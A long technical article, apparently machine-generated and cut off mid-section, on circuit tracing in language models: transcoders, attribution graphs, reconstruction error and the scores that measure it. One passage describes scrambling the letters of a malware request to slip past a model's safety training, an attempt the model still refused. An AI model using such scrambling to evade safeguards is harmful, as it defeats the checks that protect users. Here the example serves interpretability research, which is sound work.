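# The limits of circuit tracing in language models: reconstruction error, components left out, and missing attention

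## How does circuit tracing describe what a language model computes?

Circuit tracing is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. It produces a graph for one prompt and one output of a language model. The nodes represent pieces of the prompt and concepts active inside the model, and the arrows show how strongly each node pushed the next one up or down. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the AI company Anthropic, and their paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the form that later work mostly follows. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

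These graphs describe only part of the model's computation. Some of the rest is in error terms that nobody can interpret, and some is lost when researchers prune the graph to a manageable size. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as given. How much these gaps matter depends on how the graph is built, so the construction is explained first.

Circuit tracing is an attempt to show the steps a language model takes to produce its output. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG", completing the acronym NDAG. The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the answer. It must have picked out the right words, taken their first letters and put them in order.

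### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words, word fragments and special symbols) and predicts the next token, one at a time. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned in training, and each layer reads the vector and adds to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

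Each layer has two parts. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token position separately. In a large model, it has thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

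The attention heads, indexed by $h$ above, are the only components that move information from one position to another. In the acronym prompt they have to carry something from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the end of the text, because the MLP at the last position has no access to those words otherwise. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit decides where the head attends. It computes a query from the current position $i$ and a key from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, compares them, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

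$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big( (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) \big).$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit decides what the head moves once the pattern is there:

$$\text{attn}_h(x)_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

In the second formula, the weights $A_{ij}$ depend nonlinearly on the stream, but if we treat them as fixed numbers, the head's output is a linear function of the stream. The whole method relies on this linearity, which means, for example, that doubling what is written at "Digital" doubles what arrives at the end.

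### From neurons to features

Such a graph is hard to read if its units are neurons, the obvious choice, because most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little.

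*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When the features were sparse (each mostly zero), it stored extra ones at oblique angles. Overlap then does little harm, because overlapping features are seldom active together and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. The experiments used toy networks and artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is unclear what carries over to real networks. Still, the result gave researchers a reason to look for concepts in sparse combinations of neurons.

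The standard tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It reads an activation vector $x$, computes a long list of feature activations that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes feature activity, so after training few features are active on any given input. People can often name what a feature represents, such as French text or a particular city.

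An SAE describes what is in a vector at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next vector from it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate this problem with an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose a feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and silencing it on one prompt weakens a feature after the MLP. The influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its size depends on what else is active. The result on that prompt therefore doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some other prompts where the Polish surname feature fires.

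A transcoder gets around this by a small change in the training target. It reads the *input* of the MLP and has to predict the MLP's *output*, so the loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2$ plus the sparsity penalty. Now the features bridge the nonlinear part of the layer and can stand in for it. Each has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when it does. For two features at the same token position, in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is

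$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\text{its decoder} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder}).$$

The bracket does not depend on the prompt, so researchers can compute it once from the weights and examine it without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues did the same for one first-layer feature of GPT-2 small, an old and much studied language model, using token embeddings in place of decoders. The tokens with the strongest weights onto the feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

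The change of target doesn't seem to make transcoders less interpretable or less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which was which, and found 41 and 38 of them interpretable, respectively, which is roughly equal. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures at six places in one image-generation model and found the transcoders equal or modestly better at the same sparsity.

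Circuits built from transcoders date back to two 2024 papers. One is by Dunefsky and colleagues, who credit earlier authors with proposing the transcoder but not exploring it. The other, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* by Ge, Zhu and colleagues, replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds attention scores fixed. Every edge of the graph is then exactly linear, so attribution needs no approximation. The graph also included the parts that the features failed to reconstruct, as "uninterpretable leaf nodes", which Ge, Zhu and colleagues removed before isolating a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues leave these nodes in, which makes the gaps visible, and replace the ordinary transcoder with a larger one.

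### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, so it is called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). A model often amplifies the same information repeatedly over many layers, and a graph built from PLTs then shows a long chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace that chain with a single feature, because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

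Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the true output of the MLP there. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT rebuilds the MLP output from the features of this layer and all earlier layers together:

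$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A feature thus has one encoder and several decoders, one for each layer to which it writes. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

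In the penalty, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all decoders of feature $i$, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds only slightly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents the same architecture with bias terms added.

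The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token position. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Training so many decoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A university group can train smaller ones. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight such chips.

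Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take more compute than per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but they give shorter explanations. On an analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. However, a single CLT feature can skip over several layers, and the original model may do something in those layers that the graph misses.

### A replacement for the whole model, and one for a single prompt

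After training the CLT, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs' outputs with the CLT's reconstructions $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and let attention run as before. The resulting replacement model can process any text, but it only roughly copies the original. Each layer's error changes the input to the next, so the CLT soon receives activations unlike any in its training. On a test set of moderately hard prompts, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time.

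For the study of a particular prompt they therefore build something closer to the original, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record three sets of numbers. One is the attention pattern of every head. Another is the normalization denominators: before a layer reads the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, and this division is nonlinear too. The last is the reconstruction error at every layer and every position,

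$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

Then they run the replacement model with the recorded attention patterns and denominators held fixed and the recorded errors added back as constants. On that prompt, its activations and logits exactly match those of the original model.

At the first layer, the features receive the same stream as in the original run, so they take the same values, and $\hat{y}^{1} + e^{1}$ equals $y^{1}$ by the definition of $e^{1}$. The stream leaving the layer therefore matches the original. In the next layer, attention applies the recorded pattern to this stream and gives the recorded output, so the features again take their original values and $\hat{y}^{2} + e^{2}$ equals $y^{2}$. The same is true of every later layer, so the logits match too, and for the acronym prompt the local replacement model gives "DAG" exactly the same probability as the original model did.

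This perfect match is not evidence for the features, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the CLT. If every feature in a CLT were zero on every prompt, $e^{\ell}$ would be the entire MLP output and the match would still be perfect, but the graph would contain only tokens, errors and logits, with no concepts. Likewise, two CLTs with quite different features would give two different accounts of "DAG", both exact.

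Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The replacement can likewise diverge from the original model when researchers turn off a feature, because the original recomputes everything downstream, including attention, while the replacement keeps the same constants. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models' responses match, which only experiments can establish. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses about the original model, to be tested by intervening on it.

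### The attribution graph

In the local replacement model, the only nonlinear step is the threshold inside each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so a feature's input can be split into contributions from each source. The attribution graph shows these contributions. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes that hold the vectors $e^{\ell}$, and the most probable output tokens.

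An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

that is, the activation of the source times a linear weight that is fixed for the prompt. The weight collects every route by which what $s$ writes can reach $t$ without passing through another feature:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} \, J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

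The left factor of the product is the decoder of $s$ for layer $\ell$, and the right factor is the encoder of $t$. The matrix $J$ between them is a sum over paths, where each path is a product of steps. Staying in the residual stream for a layer leaves the vector unchanged, and passing through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. A PLT has only one decoder per feature, so the outer sum disappears. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler form to trace circuits in a model that takes images as well as text.

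In an example with invented numbers, a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4, and an attention head attends from the end of the prompt to that word with weight 0.5. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the head's OV matrix, then taking the dot product with the encoder vector of a feature for saying a word that starts with D, gives 0.3. The edge between the two features is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the attention weight were 0.1, the edge would be 0.12. The edge depends on the attention weight as much as on the other two factors, but the calculation takes that weight as given.

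The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its input before the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the direct effects as exact in this sense, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators. Computing the edges takes one backward pass through the model for each target node, with gradients blocked at every nonlinearity. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

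The full graph is far too big to look at. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it according to each node's influence on the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the inputs of every node sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $A$. Its entry for a pair of nodes is the share of the target's input that comes directly from the source. The square $A^2$ holds the shares over two steps, $A^3$ those over three, and the total is

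$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

*Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The thresholds are arbitrary, as the paper says, and were chosen by hand to get graphs of a workable size.

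A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. As a last step, researchers sort them by hand into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases or contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so researchers group them into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

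The finished diagram for "DAG" has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" promote features for saying D as the first letter, those for "Analytics" promote A as the second, and those for "Group" promote G as the third. Later features for saying "DA" followed by something, and for saying "DAG" itself, raise the logit of the answer. Each word also has a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads alone. The diagram also includes features for being inside an acronym and, more specifically, inside one that starts with N. When Ameisen and colleagues set the "Digital" features to the negative of their normal value, the features for a leading D and for "DA" weakened, much as expected from the diagram.

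Others have since applied the method to models other than Anthropic's. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that uses the same pruning thresholds, 0.8 and 0.98, by default. It now works with ready-made transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen used it on the Qwen-3 family to study how a model chooses "an" before writing "accountant". Attention patterns remain fixed in this work too, and Draye and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their own software.

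### Where something is left out

Each step in building the graph leaves out part of the model's computation. The trained CLT does not reconstruct the MLP outputs exactly, and error nodes represent the difference. An error node has outgoing edges, so it can raise or lower a feature's activation or a logit, but it has no incoming edges. A path traced backwards from "DAG" therefore ends when it reaches an error node, and the graph does not show how the original model produced that error vector.

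The graph also omits neurons and some features. The CLT replaces the neurons, so none of them appears as a node. An edge is an activation times a weight, so a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges. If the model gave its answer because something in the prompt suppressed a feature, the graph of active features does not show this. Pruning removes many weak contributions, which may add up. The hand-drawn diagrams are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as the features in an addition problem that only indicate that it is a maths problem.

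Finally, the graph treats the attention patterns and the normalization denominators as constants. It shows what a head carried from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. In the acronym example, "National" is part of the organisation's name but has almost no influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by changing where the heads attend.

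## How much of the computation is left in error terms?

Ameisen and colleagues measured the reconstruction errors of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by the size of the error vectors, by how often the model's prediction changes when the errors are not added back, and by the share of a graph's influence that starts at error nodes. A transcoder can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized error (the error as a fraction of the size of the MLP output) of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. Its L0, the average number of features active at one token position, was 88. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. Haiku's CLT had nearly twice the error even though it had three times as many features and used more of them at each token. Model size may not be the only reason, since Haiku's CLT was also trained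 on a different data mix that included fine-tuning text as well as ordinary text.

With an error of 11.5%, the replacement model matches the original's top prediction on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from an open text dataset and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit probably lowers the match rate, because it removes easy tokens on which the two models would agree more often. Requiring a correct prediction probably raises it, because this removes tokens where the original model was so uncertain that a small disturbance could change its top prediction. The 50% therefore applies to moderately hard predictions, not to text in general. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

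### How small errors grow from layer to layer

Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's as they enter layer $\ell$. One layer later, the difference is

$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \delta^{\ell} + \Delta\text{attn}^{\ell} + \Delta\hat{y}^{\ell} - e^{\ell}.$$

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, which stays in the stream because layers only add to it. The two middle terms are the reactions to that difference. The attention heads compute their queries and keys from the altered stream, so they may attend to different words. The CLT's features also take the altered stream as input, and because JumpReLU has a threshold, a small change can switch a feature fully on or off. The CLT's errors may well be larger than 11.5% on such unfamiliar input. The last term is the CLT's ordinary reconstruction error at this layer, which it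 would make even on the original model's activations.

If each of the 17 layers with an MLP had a 4% chance (an invented number) of changing the top token, independently of the others, the top token would stay the same with probability $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$. Real layers aren't independent, but small errors across many layers can produce a match rate of one half even if no single layer is badly wrong.

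Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at every position. The paper attributes the drop to the early layers, whose processing of image patches is hard to replace, though compounding errors probably contribute too.

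In the local replacement model, $\delta$ is zero throughout, so the errors don't grow in this way, but they still appear in the graph as error nodes.

### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both, which use the influence matrix $B$ from the pruning step.

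The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e},$$

where $t$ is the output. Only tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every route traced backwards ends at one or the other, and their shares add up to one.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes directly from features or tokens. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

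$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

The output itself counts in this average with a weight of one.

In an invented example, the output draws 0.6 of its input from feature F1, 0.3 from feature F2 and 0.1 from an error node. F1 draws half its input from a token and half from another error node. F2 draws all its input from a token. The replacement score is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.60.$$

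The remaining 0.40 starts at error nodes: 0.1 reaches the output directly and 0.3 reaches it through F1. For completeness, the weights of the output, F1 and F2 are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and their shares of error-free input are 0.9, 0.5 and 1. The score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.3} = \frac{1.5}{1.9} \approx 0.79.$$

Completeness comes out higher because it credits the output with everything it receives from F1, even though half of F1's own input is unexplained.

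For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the CLT graph. The graph from PLTs with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. These values are for one prompt, but switching from PLTs to CLTs also improved the scores across their evaluation set of 260 prompts, and by more than any other change in method.

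The PLT graph was almost as complete as the CLT graph at each step, but much less of its influence could be traced to the prompt, probably because its paths are longer. On the analogy prompt about capitals, paths in the CLT graph averaged 2.3 steps. If about 80% of the input is kept at each step backwards, $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ remains after 2.3 steps. For the PLT graph, with 3.7 steps and 78% kept at each, $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ remains. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close agreement with 0.61 and 0.37 is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a graph with a completeness score of 0.8 can lose much of the influence over several steps. A researcher who wants to trace an answer back to the prompt therefore needs the replacement score.

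Neither score can be interpreted on its own, because using more features raises both without making the graph easier to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph made from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes, but nobody could read it. Researchers should therefore report the L0 with both scores.

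The scores also depend on the prompts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies them to graphs of 300 conversations, both scores rose with conversation length, for reasons the paper leaves open. Some tools also use the same names for different scores. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, the scores count only features that a user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A low score there may mean only that the user left many features ungrouped.

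### A refusal that cannot be traced

The method fails completely on some prompts, which average error figures don't reveal. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware with the letters and capitals of several words scrambled, apparently to get it past the model's safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused anyway. The graph should have shown how the model recognised the request, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active where the model's answer begins, but the graph did not show what had activated them.

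The CLT was likely to do badly on this prompt because training minimises the average error over a large sample of text, and rare kinds of input hardly affect that average. With a limited number of features, the CLT will mostly learn common patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that even their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. Scrambled words also break into unusual sequences of tokens, which the model has to combine in its early layers. If no CLT feature activates on the result, the reconstruction is close to zero and the error node contains nearly all of the MLP output.

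Training constrains the CLT only on its training text. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT with zero error on that text might still have learned a different function from the MLPs, and could then have large errors on other inputs.

This matters for safety research because jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, are often deliberately unusual. The 21.7% for Haiku is an average, so it gives little idea of the error on such a prompt. Researchers would have to check the error nodes in that prompt's graph. Published averages may also leave out some difficult inputs. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, discard tokens with extremely large activations in both training and evaluation. Nearly all of these are the first token of a text, so the effect on their average is probably small.

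### Errors in open transcoders

Anthropic's models and CLTs are not public, so most researchers work with open ones. Their papers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. For one layer it is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average MLP output. A transcoder that always gave this average would have an FVU of 100%. The lengths are squared, so the percentages look smaller than the errors are. At an FVU of 27%, the typical error vector is about half as long ($\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$) as the typical deviation of the output from its average.

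That is roughly the error of the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. It uses TopK, which activates a fixed number of features per token, here the 360 with the highest scores across all layers. A CLT with JumpReLU, as in Anthropic's work, did worse on the same model, with an FVU of 32.2% and 452 active features, and 41% of its features had stopped firing. Zhuo and colleagues say JumpReLU is sensitive to the strength of the sparsity penalty, so a different setting might have done better.

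The error was highest in the middle layers, so a graph for this model is least complete there. In a version with exactly 10 active features in each layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. When the layers could share the budget of active features, the middle layers got more, but their FVU fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

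Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model explain about 70–80% of the variance, or an FVU of 20–30%. The table puts these results next to Anthropic's.

| Model | Features in the CLT | L0 | Error | Replacement | Completeness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) | Ameisen and colleagues |
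| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | – | – | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million (Llama) | under 100 (Llama) | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Draye and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% | 0.59 | 0.90 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, shared TopK | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | 0.62 | 0.90 | Zhuo and colleagues |

The rows differ in model, text and prompts, so small gaps between them mean little. The two CLTs for Qwen are easier to compare, because Zhuo and colleagues scored them on the same 100 prompts. For Qwen, about 40% of the influence on an average output starts at error nodes, even though about 90% of the input to important nodes comes from features or tokens. The GPT-2 and Llama graphs have higher scores at a similar level of error. Those models have fewer layers, so influence can probably leak into error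 nodes at fewer steps, but easier prompts could also raise the scores.

Other open releases cover more models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope 2, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, also replaces attention with sparse features, so its graphs can have errors in the attention outputs as well as in the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters but doesn't report their reconstruction errors, so users have to measure these separately.

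### What larger dictionaries and skip connections buy

The obvious way to reduce the error is to train more features. When Ameisen and colleagues increased the CLT for the 18-layer model from 300,000 to 10 million features, the error fell while L0 stayed roughly the same. For Haiku, both fell. The graph scores also improved, with large but diminishing returns. The larger CLTs were trained for longer, though, so the extra features don't account for all of the gain.

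Zhuo and colleagues isolated the effect of dictionary size by keeping the training data and the number of active features fixed. Between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, FVU fell in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 11% of the error, so an FVU of 27% would fall to about 24%. If the trend continued far beyond the tested range, halving the error would require a dictionary about 76 times as large. Doubling the number of active features instead removes about 9% of the error, but it also doubles the number of nodes the reader has to examine.

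Larger dictionaries require a lot of compute, particularly for CLTs, because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by decoding only the active features, but they still cite compute as the reason they didn't train larger CLTs.

It is also unclear how many of the additional features correspond to something in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with the two in each pair differing only in their random starting values. Increasing the number of features about 30-fold, from 32,000 to 1 million, raised the number found in both transcoders only from about 9,800 to about 22,000, and the share of all feature activations that came from these shared features fell from 30% to 14%. Which features a larger dictionary adds therefore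 seems to depend largely on chance. The features in a larger dictionary can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

Another way to reduce the error is to change the transcoder itself. With only 32 features active, a transcoder's output can vary in at most 32 directions around a given input, whereas an MLP's output can vary in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a skip connection, a single matrix that carries the input directly to the output:

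$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The matrix captures the part of the MLP that behaves like a fixed linear map, so the features can represent the rest. On the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features raised prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. The features were about as easy to interpret as they were without the matrix. The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also have skip connections.

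Paulo and colleagues expected the lower error to give better circuits, but they ran no experiments on circuits. In an attribution graph, a skip connection would work much like an attention head with a fixed pattern. Because it is linear, an earlier feature's output can pass through $W_{\text{skip}}$ and reach a later feature as part of an edge. The graph would have smaller error nodes and a higher replacement score, but some of the improvement would come from edges that pass through a large matrix nobody has interpreted. A reader would see that one feature affects another without learning what the MLPs between them did.

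Reducing the error doesn't necessarily bring the replacement's predictions closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons and passing their combined output through a trained linear map. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was much higher than with transcoders, but the predicted probabilities were closer to the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to match the predictions as well as the MLP outputs, while transcoders are normally trained on the outputs alone. But when they added further terms to the neuron replacement, including a skip connection, the FVU fell and the predictions got no closer. Some parts of an MLP's output affect the prediction much more than others, so an FVU of 27% doesn't mean that 27% of the computation is missing.

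Draye and colleagues tried to train CLTs for a high replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. They went back to minimising reconstruction error as a proxy.

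## Is the reconstruction error noise, or does it carry computation?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so Hanna and Ameisen list them as source nodes, along with the words of the prompt. But unlike a word, which comes from outside the model, an error vector is part of what the model's MLP computed from earlier activations.

How much the missing inputs matter depends on what the error vector contains. If it is noise, with no systematic relation to what later layers read, researchers can ignore it. A random vector in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.02$ with any given encoder vector, as often negative as positive, so its edges would be small and would largely cancel out. But if the error contains organised information, such as a concept for which the dictionary has no feature, the graph is missing a step of the mechanism. This is probably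 what happened with the scrambled malware request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

Most tests of this question have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not transcoders. An SAE's error is the part of an activation vector $x$ that its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls this part "dark matter".

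### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

In an early test, researchers checked whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. They ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then repeated this with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The SAE's reconstruction produced a divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random vector did, and SAE errors got a reputation for being "pathological".

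Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of this gap to the choice of random vector. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and changes in the low-variance directions may have largely no effect on the model's output. A random vector that favours no direction has much of its length in those low-variance directions. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved the activation along the difference between two vectors. In one baseline, these were random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In the other, they were real activations from elsewhere in the data. The damage from either baseline was generally much closer to the damage from SAE errors. The baseline built from random pairs nearly matched SAE errors at layer 6, but the match was less close at other layers.

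Lee and Heimersheim point out that if activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features. An SAE error that does as much damage as such a difference is therefore about as disruptive as adding some random features and removing others. This comparison makes SAE errors look less strange, though still harmful, and it doesn't show what any particular error contains.

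### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked at the content more directly by trying to predict the error from the activation. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 (the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions) and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. One predicts the squared length of the error and the other predicts the error vector itself:

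$$\|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e \approx Bx.$$

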